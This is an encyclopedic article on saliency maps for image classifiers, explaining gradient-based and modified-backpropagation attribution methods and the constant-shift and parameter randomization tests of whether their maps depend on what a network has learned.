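# Randomization Tests of Saliency Maps: Do Explanations Depend on What a Network Has Learned?

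## Saliency maps and how they were judged before 2017

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each part of an input matters to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, which sorts images into a fixed set of classes, the map has the shape of the image or of a coarser grid and is usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. A saliency method produces such a map from a network and an input. Randomization tests check whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned. They exist because some popular methods can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks.

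Engineers use saliency maps to find out why a network makes mistakes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) took VGG-16, a widely used image network with 16 layers of weights, and fine-tuned it on pictures from a search engine to classify people as doctors or nurses. It did well on other pictures from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The saliency maps had their high scores on faces and hairstyles, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. This diagnosis works only if the map reflects what the network has learned, because a method that merely traced outlines in the photograph would also have highlighted faces and hair.

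### A classifier as layers of weights

A colour photograph enters a network as a long list of numbers $x$, three for each pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write everything that follows as one formula:

$$f(x) = W^m\,\phi\big(W^{m-1}\,\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m$$

Each $W^l$ is a table of weights, each $b^l$ is a list of constants called biases, and $\phi$ is a function applied to each number separately. In the image classifiers discussed here, $\phi$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(y,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional layer is a special case of the formula in which small filters of weights slide across the picture, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. Between some layers, max pooling keeps only the largest value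 in each small region. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called the logit and written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. This random initialization already has the full architecture (filter sizes, pooling, ReLUs) but no information about cats or dogs. Training runs labelled pictures through the network, measures how far its probabilities are from the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took 70 passes through the data and about 12 days on one graphics card.

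A backward pass finds the right direction for each weight. The computer starts at the output and works down, applying the chain rule at each layer. At a table of weights, it multiplies by the transposed table. At a ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU's input on the way up was positive, and by 0 otherwise. Training needs these derivatives only for the weights, but the computer can continue down to the pixels, and most saliency methods start with the pixel derivatives.

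### Maps from the gradient

The gradient map is the plain derivative of a logit with respect to each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c^Tx + b_c$, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular photograph $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

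$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

They then took, for each pixel, the largest absolute value across the three colours. This gives an unsigned map, which keeps only the size of each score, whereas a signed map also shows whether the score is positive or negative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". They found absolute values clearer on ordinary photographs, but the sign carries information for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

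Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the multiplication can put an edge from the photograph into the map even if the gradient has none, and that a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball, even if the network recognizes it correctly.

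A plain gradient also fails where the network's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ produced the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an uninformative input such as a black image, to the real input:

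$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the rise in the output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is again an input multiplier.

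SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, addresses a different complaint, the speckle in gradient maps. It adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times, computes a map each time and averages:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best by eye, and more than 50 samples brought little further change.

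Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from another idea. It treats the logit as a quantity to share out. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the units $i$ below it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is a unit's output and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in a network of ReLUs, with the biases included in the denominator, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving gradient times input. This equivalence does not hold for LRP's other sharing rules.

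### Maps from an altered backward pass

DeconvNet, Zeiler and Fergus's method, runs the network in reverse to show what in an image excited a chosen unit. It sets every other unit in that layer to zero, then repeats three operations down to the pixels. Unpooling returns each value to the position where max pooling found the maximum, rectification applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and filtering applies the transposed filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing the gradient, except at the ReLU. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), combines the gradient's ReLU rule with DeconvNet's, so it passes back only positive values, and only where the ReLU's forward input was positive.

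Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the three rules in one notation. Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up, $R$ the value that arrives from above on the way back, and $T$ the value that continues downward. The brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it fails:

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = [y>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{DeconvNet}} = [R>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = [y>0]\,[R>0]\,R$$

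With actual numbers for a single unit, the rules come apart:

| Entered the ReLU ($y$) | Arrives from above ($R$) | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the row with 2 and −3, the unit was active, and the −3 means that raising its output slightly would lower the logit by three times as much, so the unit is evidence against the class. The gradient passes the −3 down, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard it. Springenberg and colleagues intended this because they wanted to see only what raises a unit's activation. In the row with −1 and 4, the unit was inactive, so a tiny change in its input would not affect the logit, but DeconvNet still passes the 4 down. Neither method computes a true derivative. Both are modified backpropagation methods, the general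 term for procedures that replace the gradient with their own rule for passing scores back.

Grad-CAM leaves the gradient alone and stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, 14 by 14 cells each in VGG-16, and each grid responds to one kind of visual pattern. The method averages the logit's gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid, uses the averages as weights for a sum of the grids, and drops negative totals:

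$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a blurry patch over the relevant region. To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged this map to the size of the photograph and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The combination is called Guided Grad-CAM, and all its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation.

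### Measuring how alike two maps are

Comparing two maps by number takes a similarity measure. Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares their positions in the two orderings. With $n$ pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps order the pixels the same way, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The result can depend heavily on whether the scores keep their signs. For example, two four-pixel maps with scores 4, 1, −2, −5 and −4, −1, 2, 5 have a correlation of −1, but taking absolute values makes the maps identical, with a correlation of 1.

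Spearman correlation pays no attention to which pixels are neighbours. SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from image processing and compares the maps one small window at a time. For windows $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the fraction stable when the denominator is near zero. The first factor compares overall brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern. The average over all windows is the SSIM of the two maps, and it equals 1 only if they are identical.

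Comparing histograms of gradients (HOG) measures how similar the edges in two saliency maps are. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness between neighboring pixels of a map, not a gradient of the network. The procedure divides each map into cells, totals the strength of the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the two maps' totals. The score is high when edges run the same way in the same places, even if different edges are brightest in each map.

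### Judging by eye

Few authors before 2017 compared maps in this way, and most judged them by eye. Springenberg and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with DeconvNet and the plain gradient and recommended it for its sharper, cleaner images. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran several methods on photographs of a bird and a saxophone and counted the sharpness of guided backpropagation as progress in the field. They also noticed that networks with lower error rates gave more sharply focused guided backpropagation maps, and took this as a clue to why those networks did better. Smilkov and colleagues explained that researchers relied on visual inspection because no ground truth exists for which pixels a network used. They inspected 200 random images and checked whether the highlights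 fell on the object. Visual appeal is a weak criterion because a map can be sharp only because the photograph is sharp, and someone who expects to see a bird will like a map with a bird in it even if the network relied on the branch.

Some checks were numerical. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to draw boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their error was 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, a respectable result for a network trained without bounding boxes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and watched the probability of the correct class fall when the square covered the object. Selvaraju and colleagues used this occlusion procedure to make reference maps and computed their rank correlation with each method's maps. Averaged over 2,510 images, the correlations were 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261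 for Guided Grad-CAM. Their own method scored highest, but all three correlations are low.

The related faithfulness test hides or alters the parts that a map marks as important and measures how much the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted it because altered photographs are unlike the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They also distrusted comparing maps with boxes drawn around objects, since a network may legitimately use the leaf to recognize the butterfly. Every empirical test they could think of mixed up the network's errors with the method's, so they turned to axioms instead. One of them, sensitivity, requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all violate it.

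### Maps that hardly changed with the class

In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for the "cat" logit should differ from the map for the "dog" logit. Selvaraju and colleagues found the two guided backpropagation maps nearly identical. They then showed 43 online workers maps for pictures with exactly two kinds of object and asked which kind each map explained. Across 90 image-class pairs, each rated nine times, the workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than chance. They were right 53.33% of the time with DeconvNet, although its maps were less attractive, and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation maps did still reflect the network to some extent. When 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, they rated VGG-16 slightly more reliable from the guided backpropagation maps alone. Smilkov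 and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation separated classes worst, and left the reason as an open question.

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi made the check more systematic. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and recorded which ReLUs were active and where each maximum in the pooling layers lay. They kept this record fixed and started the backward pass from the most active unit, then from another unit chosen at random, then from a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely changed for DeconvNet, the plain gradient or a variant with guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, and they changed least when the backward pass began in the deepest layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the record from the forward pass determines the picture and that the choice of unit hardly matters.

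Their segmentation experiment shows how a method with this defect could still score well. They used the maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs and measured the overlap with its true outline. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.07% and the guided rule 55.57%, compared with 46.27% for a fixed blob that ignored the photograph. More than half of the object categories were absent from the network's training classes. The maps found whatever was in the foreground, so a good localization score is not evidence that a map explains the class.

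Nie and colleagues repeated the check on VGG-16 with a photograph of a tabby cat, computing maps for the highest logit and several others chosen at random. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps were almost the same for every logit, while the gradient map changed greatly. They then picked two logits at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

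The papers agree on DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. They disagree on whether the plain gradient is sensitive to the class, although Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as support for its sensitivity. The two papers used different networks and different measures. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye, and a speckled gradient map can look much the same for two classes, with its bright region over the same animal, even when thousands of individual pixels change value. A pixel-by-pixel distance registers all of those changes. This difference in measures may explain the disagreement, but neither paper tested it.

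## The constant-shift test of 2017

The comparisons between classes checked whether the map changed when the method explained a different answer. Late in 2017, researchers at Google Brain and the Technical University of Berlin did the reverse, altering something that had no effect on the network's answer and checking whether the map stayed the same. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) calls the desired property input invariance, meaning that a saliency method must mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. If a transformation doesn't change the output, it shouldn't change the map either.

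The test added a constant to every image, an ordinary step in preparing data. For example, one network may receive a handwritten digit with black stored as 0 and white as 1, while another receives the same digit with black as −1 and white as 0.

### How the bias cancels the shift

Let network 1 take images $x$ and network 2 take images $x+m$, where $m$ is the same for every image. Before its ReLU, a neuron in the first layer of network 1 computes $z = w^Tx + b_1$. Network 2 has the same weights everywhere and differs only in the first layer's biases:

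$$b_2 = b_1 - w^Tm$$

On the shifted image, the same neuron in network 2 computes

$$w^T(x+m) + b_2 = w^Tx + w^Tm + b_1 - w^Tm = z$$

Every first-layer neuron has the same output in both networks, so the logits are equal for every image: $f_2(x+m) = f_1(x)$. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradients are equal too. The derivation also works if $m$ varies from pixel to pixel.

The linear model $f_1(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ illustrates the effect on the maps for a two-pixel image whose first pixel is white and second is black. If −1 is added to both pixels, the bias must become $1 - (-2+3) = 0$ to keep the output the same, so $f_2(x) = 2x_1 - 3x_2$.

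| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |

Gradient times input gives all the credit to the white pixel in network 1 and all to the black pixel in network 2, although the picture and the output are the same for both networks.

### Which maps stayed the same

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on images coded from 0 to 1, and it reached 98.3% accuracy. They then changed its biases to make a second network for images coded from −1 to 0, and compared the two networks' heatmaps.

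The gradient map, guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed, giving identical maps for both networks. PatternNet is a modified backpropagation method that sends scores back through patterns estimated from the training data. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, adds DeconvNet to the list and explains that these methods pass because they do not multiply by the input. Gradient times input failed. SmoothGrad only averages another method's maps, so it had the same result as that method.

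Kindermans and colleagues tested integrated gradients with two baselines, which they call reference points, and the result depended on which one they used. The black baseline fills an image with the smallest pixel value in the data, which is 0 for network 1 and −1 for network 2. It shifts with the images, so the difference $x - x'$ between image and baseline stays the same, and so does the map. The zero baseline is 0 for both networks, so the difference and the map both change.

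Deep Taylor decomposition, which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, also uses reference points, but it needs one for every neuron. Like LRP, it shares out the logit layer by layer. A neuron with relevance $R$ gives input $i$ the share

$$R_i = \frac{w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i})}{w^Tx}\,R$$

where $x_0$ is the neuron's reference point. Setting $x_0 = 0$ gives the basic LRP rule, which contains the raw input and therefore fails. PatternAttribution, a method that several of the same researchers had introduced earlier in 2017, sets $x_0 = x - a\,w^Tx$ instead. The input then cancels, leaving $R_i = w_i a_i R$. In a linear model the vector $a$ comes from the covariance between the inputs and the neuron's output, and a covariance does not change when a constant is added to one of the quantities. Kindermans and colleagues use a variant of this formula for ReLU neurons and found identical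 maps with it.

### A shift that draws a picture

A uniform shift is a mild case. Kindermans and colleagues next chose an $m$ that was an image of checkered boxes and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The boxes appeared in the saliency maps.

| Method | Adding −1 to every pixel | Adding checkered boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | map changes | map changes |
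| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same map | map changes |
| Deep Taylor, LRP reference point | map changes | map changes |
| Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution reference point | same map | same map |

The black baseline failed this time because it has one value everywhere and cannot follow a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

They also worked backwards from a picture they wanted to see. Let $\hat s$ be a hand-drawn cat and $x$ a particular digit. Gradient times input for network 2 is $(x+m)$ multiplied by the gradient, so the shift that turns this product into the cat is

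$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f_1/\partial x} - x$$

They clipped $m$ to the range from −0.3 to 0.3 because otherwise the map would have shown only the cat and not the digit. Network 2 classified the digit exactly as before, and a cat was visible in the maps of every attribution method except PatternAttribution. The cat appears because the pattern is in network 2's input. The biases cancel it inside the network, but multiplying by the input copies it into the map. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice an equally false explanation of a sound recording.

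As a partial remedy, they also suggested normalizing the data to counter the shift. Subtracting each pixel's average over the training set would do this for any constant shift, because the average moves by the same amount as the images. They warned that other transformations would need other corrections.

### Why guided backpropagation passes

Guided backpropagation passes this test exactly. Its rule depends on the weights, on which ReLUs received a positive input, and on the signs of the values passed back from the layer above, all of which are the same in both networks.

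The two networks have the same weights by construction, so the test cannot show whether a map depends on those weights. A method that drew the same picture for every network and image would pass, and so would an edge filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels, at least when the shift is uniform. Guided backpropagation passed in 2017, but in 2018 its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones.

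Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give an example of a change that such methods miss. In the network $f(x) = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_0x+b_0) + b_1$, changing $b_1$ by any amount changes every output but leaves the gradient, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps unchanged.

### Should the baseline move with the images?

The main objection concerns the zero baseline. An input of 0 is a black pixel in network 1 but a white one in network 2, where every pixel has been lowered by 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore compares the digit with a black image in network 1 and a white image in network 2, so the two maps should differ.

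Tan (2022) repeated the experiment in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* and called the original comparison unfair because the black baseline moved with the images while the zero baseline did not. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, he recovered the original map.

The mathematics behind this is older than the test. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that a family of methods that includes integrated gradients gives unchanged scores if the input, the baseline and the function are all shifted or stretched together. For a shift, the proof is short. Since $f_2(u) = f_1(u-m)$,

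$$(x_i + m_i - x'_i - m_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_2(x'+m+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_1(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The constant cancels out of the difference between the input and the baseline, and the gradient at each point on the shifted path equals the gradient at the matching point on the original path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates this with a model built for Fahrenheit and then adjusted to Celsius. The scores do not change as long as the input and the baseline still represent the same temperatures.

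Tan disagrees about shifts that vary across the image. After adding a cross-shaped pattern to the images and to the zero baseline, Tan could not recover the original map, and concluded that such a shift produces an entirely new model. This conflicts with the proof, which applies to each pixel separately. The two-pixel model is consistent with the proof. Adding (0, 2) to the image gives the input (1, 2), and changing the bias to 7 keeps the output at 3. Integrated gradients gives (2, −6) from the zero baseline, but (2, 0) from the baseline (0, 2), the same as in network 1. Tan's argument rests on curves of the network's uncertainty over a range of pixel values, which changed shape after the cross was added. These curves cover only images with the same value at every pixel. Adding the cross to those images makes them non-uniform, so the new curves leave out the images that correspond to the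 original ones. If the image and the baseline both shift by the same cross and the biases are adjusted to match, integrated gradients must return the original map, so Tan's failure to recover it probably has some other cause.

The objection therefore succeeds for integrated gradients, even against the checkered boxes and the cat. It is harder to apply to gradient times input and LRP, because the user doesn't set a baseline for them. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that these methods have a baseline anyway. In a linear model without a constant term, the natural score $w_ix_i$ is the special case $\hat x = 0$ of the general answer, $w_i(x_i - \hat x_i)$. On this view, the shift test exposed a hidden choice of baseline, which depends on how the data are coded.

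They showed how much the choice of baseline matters, using a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. For a simulated 2022, the network gave 15.4°C. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gave most of the credit to the band between 55°S and 55°N, because the scores had to account for all 15.4 degrees. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, for which the network estimated 14.1°C, the scores had to account for only 1.3 degrees, and they highlighted regions such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean. Both maps are correct, but a reader who does not know the baseline could easily mistake one for the other.

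### Later repetitions and reassessments

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, the same three researchers, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), had already tested whether the effect comes from editing the biases by hand, which nobody does in practice. They trained a convolutional network on 450,000 synthetic images to decide whether circular or square frames covered more area. Frame pixels were 1 and the background was 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases to compensate. Gradients, SmoothGrad, PatternAttribution and Deep SHAP, which scores inputs against samples of the data, gave similar maps before and after the shift. So did an LRP variant that shares relevance equally among the inputs in the lowest layers.

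The maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and the other LRP rules changed drastically. The frames now had the value 0, so these methods gave their bodies no score and highlighted only their outlines. A network trained from scratch on the shifted images gave very similar maps. The problem can therefore arise even when nobody edits the biases, if the objects of interest are coded as 0. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest reading such maps as comparisons with an all-zero image.

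Srinivas and Fleuret trace the problem to the format of saliency maps. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters, so a map with $D$ scores has no entry for the bias. They define weak dependence, a looser requirement related to input invariance, under which the map should not vary with the input wherever the network behaves as one linear function. They then prove that no saliency map can in general satisfy both weak dependence and completeness, which they define broadly as being able to recover the output from the map and the input. They illustrate the conflict with integrated gradients, using a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), although the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at both points.

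Their own remedy keeps the gradient and adds a score for every bias. For a ReLU network the two parts account for the whole output:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f^T x + \nabla_b f^T b$$

In the two-pixel example, the sum is 2 + 0 + 1 for network 1 and 0 + 3 + 0 for network 2. The total is the same, but the shift has moved credit between the pixels and the bias. FullGrad, the map based on this formula, includes gradient times input as one of its terms, so it is not guaranteed to pass the shift test either.

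Later papers have drawn on the test in different ways. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties of explanations, turns input invariance into a score for how much an explanation changes when a constant is added to the input. It describes the constant as having no effect on the output, which is true only if the biases change to match. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) needs no second network, because it measures whether explanations respect symmetries that a single model already has. For example, the output of a heart-signal classifier may not depend on where in the recording the heartbeat falls. A baseline with one value throughout stays the same when the signal is shifted in time, so the dispute over shifted baselines does not arise.

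*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites Kindermans and colleagues mainly as evidence that the zero baseline is unreliable and that the baseline must suit the task. By 2026, some papers assumed from the start that a reference point was necessary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) holds that every method of this kind requires one, whether or not the user sees it, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

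Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard model of chaos, and calculated the correct explanations from the equations. They made separate reference answers for plain gradients, for methods with a built-in baseline, such as gradient times input and LRP, and for methods with a baseline the user picks. A gradient map and a gradient-times-input map can therefore differ without either being wrong. The network's explanations could still be wrong, and were sometimes furthest from the reference answers in the states where it forecast best.

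## The parameter randomization test of 2018

Guided backpropagation passed the constant-shift test because the test's two networks had the same weights. Julius Adebayo and Been Kim, who had both worked on that test at Google Brain, then joined other colleagues to study what happens to saliency maps when the weights change. Their parameter randomization test compares the maps a method produces for a trained network before and after random numbers replace some or all of the network's weights.

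A saliency map can reveal a network's mistakes, as in the example of the doctors and nurses, only if it depends on the network's weights. A method that gives nearly the same map for trained and random weights cannot help with debugging, however convincing its maps look.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) state this principle generally in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Every saliency method has invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that leave its maps the same. Some invariances are desirable, like the one Kindermans and colleagues looked for in 2017. An invariance is a reason to reject a method only if the user's task depends on what the method is insensitive to.

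### From a workshop paper to a conference paper

The test first appeared in a workshop paper by four of the same authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They used 200 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and 200 MNIST digits. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers a few layers at a time, starting at the output, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between each new saliency map and the original.

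Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change. The correlations for the gradient map and integrated gradients fell at first, then held fairly steady as randomization moved through the middle layers. The gradient map changed most as randomization neared the input. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the methods, as a group, give similar explanations for random and trained networks.

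Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three researchers who had introduced integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about*. They pointed out that the correlations for integrated gradients were computed from absolute values, which hide whether a pixel counts for or against a class.

The longer paper that Adebayo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, also reported signed correlations and reached the narrower conclusion that only some methods failed, with the gradient no longer among them. In the published NIPS reviews (2018), reviewers of the submitted draft liked the idea but disagreed about the evidence. One rated the draft marginally below acceptance because it relied on visual comparisons where measurements would have been easy to make. Another raised the score to 8 after Adebayo and colleagues added more methods and some ImageNet results.

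### Three ways to randomize the weights

All three versions of the test start with a reference map, which the method computes for one photograph using the trained network. In full randomization, the tester replaces every weight, computes the map for the same photograph again, and measures how similar the new map is to the reference.

Cascading randomization reaches the same end point in steps:

1. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, and leave all other layers as trained. Compute the map and its similarity to the reference.
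2. Replace the next layer down as well, and compare again.
3. Continue until the bottom layer is random too.

The test plots the similarity between the original map and the map after randomization against the number of randomized layers. The first point, where only the top layer is random, is especially informative, because a map that does not change there cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

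When the cascade reaches a low layer, all the layers above it are already random, so the curve doesn't show how much that layer matters by itself. Independent randomization measures this by randomizing one layer at a time and keeping the trained weights everywhere else. The tester records the similarity, then restores the layer before moving on to the next.

A network with two hidden units provides a numerical example of the cascade. Its output is $v_1\,\text{ReLU}(a \cdot x) + v_2\,\text{ReLU}(b \cdot x)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the two units, and the input is $x = (3, 1)$.

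| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | $(v_1, v_2)$ | Output | Gradient map | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 6 | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Top layer random | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | −2 | (−2, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Both layers random | (1, −2) | (−1, 1) | (1, −3) | 1 | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |

With a random top layer, the output drops from 6 to −2 and the gradient map changes. The guided map keeps its proportions, because the ReLU rule discards the negative top weight whether it is −1 or −3. After scaling to a common range, (2, 2) and (1, 1) look identical. With only two units, this result depends on which random weights are drawn, and top weights of (−3, 1) would have changed the guided map to (1, −1). In wide networks, many random contributions average out, which is partly why guided maps change little there.

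### Networks, random weights and similarity scores

The largest network in the NeurIPS paper was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 93.9% of test images. It consists of blocks that each contain several filters of different sizes, so Adebayo and colleagues randomized it block by block, including the biases and the variables of its normalization layers. The 17 stages covered the logits, 11 mixed blocks and five ordinary convolutional layers.

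They also trained two small networks on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. One had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. The other had fully connected layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units and reached 98.7%.

The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. For the small convolutional network, the distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A reviewer asked how much the results depended on this choice, and what justified it if the network had started training from a different distribution. Adebayo and colleagues report that uniformly distributed weights gave the same results.

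The scale of the random numbers probably matters less than the reviewer feared. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the gradient map by the same constant, and scaling the map for display removes the difference. This argument does not cover networks with biases, and it does not address random weights that match the statistics of the trained ones.

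The same reviewer asked what would happen if the randomization started at the input and moved upwards, and whether the classifier layer would still matter most. The appendix of the final paper includes such a bottom-up cascade. The order matters in the two-unit network. Randomizing only the bottom layer changes the guided map from (2, 2) to (2, −4), whereas the map survives the first step in the top-down order.

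Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 and measured similarity in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation of the signed maps
- Spearman rank correlation of their absolute values
- SSIM, with windows five pixels wide
- correlation of histograms of gradients (HOG), with cells of 16 by 16 pixels

They used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet, because these measures suit natural photographs better than small digits and clothes.

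"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with masks of random noise to show what a low score looks like. For the gradient map, the four average scores were between −0.0016 and 0.0004. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also scored close to zero, as did pairs of noise masks. The largest value was 0.078, for the HOG correlation between two masks of uniform noise.

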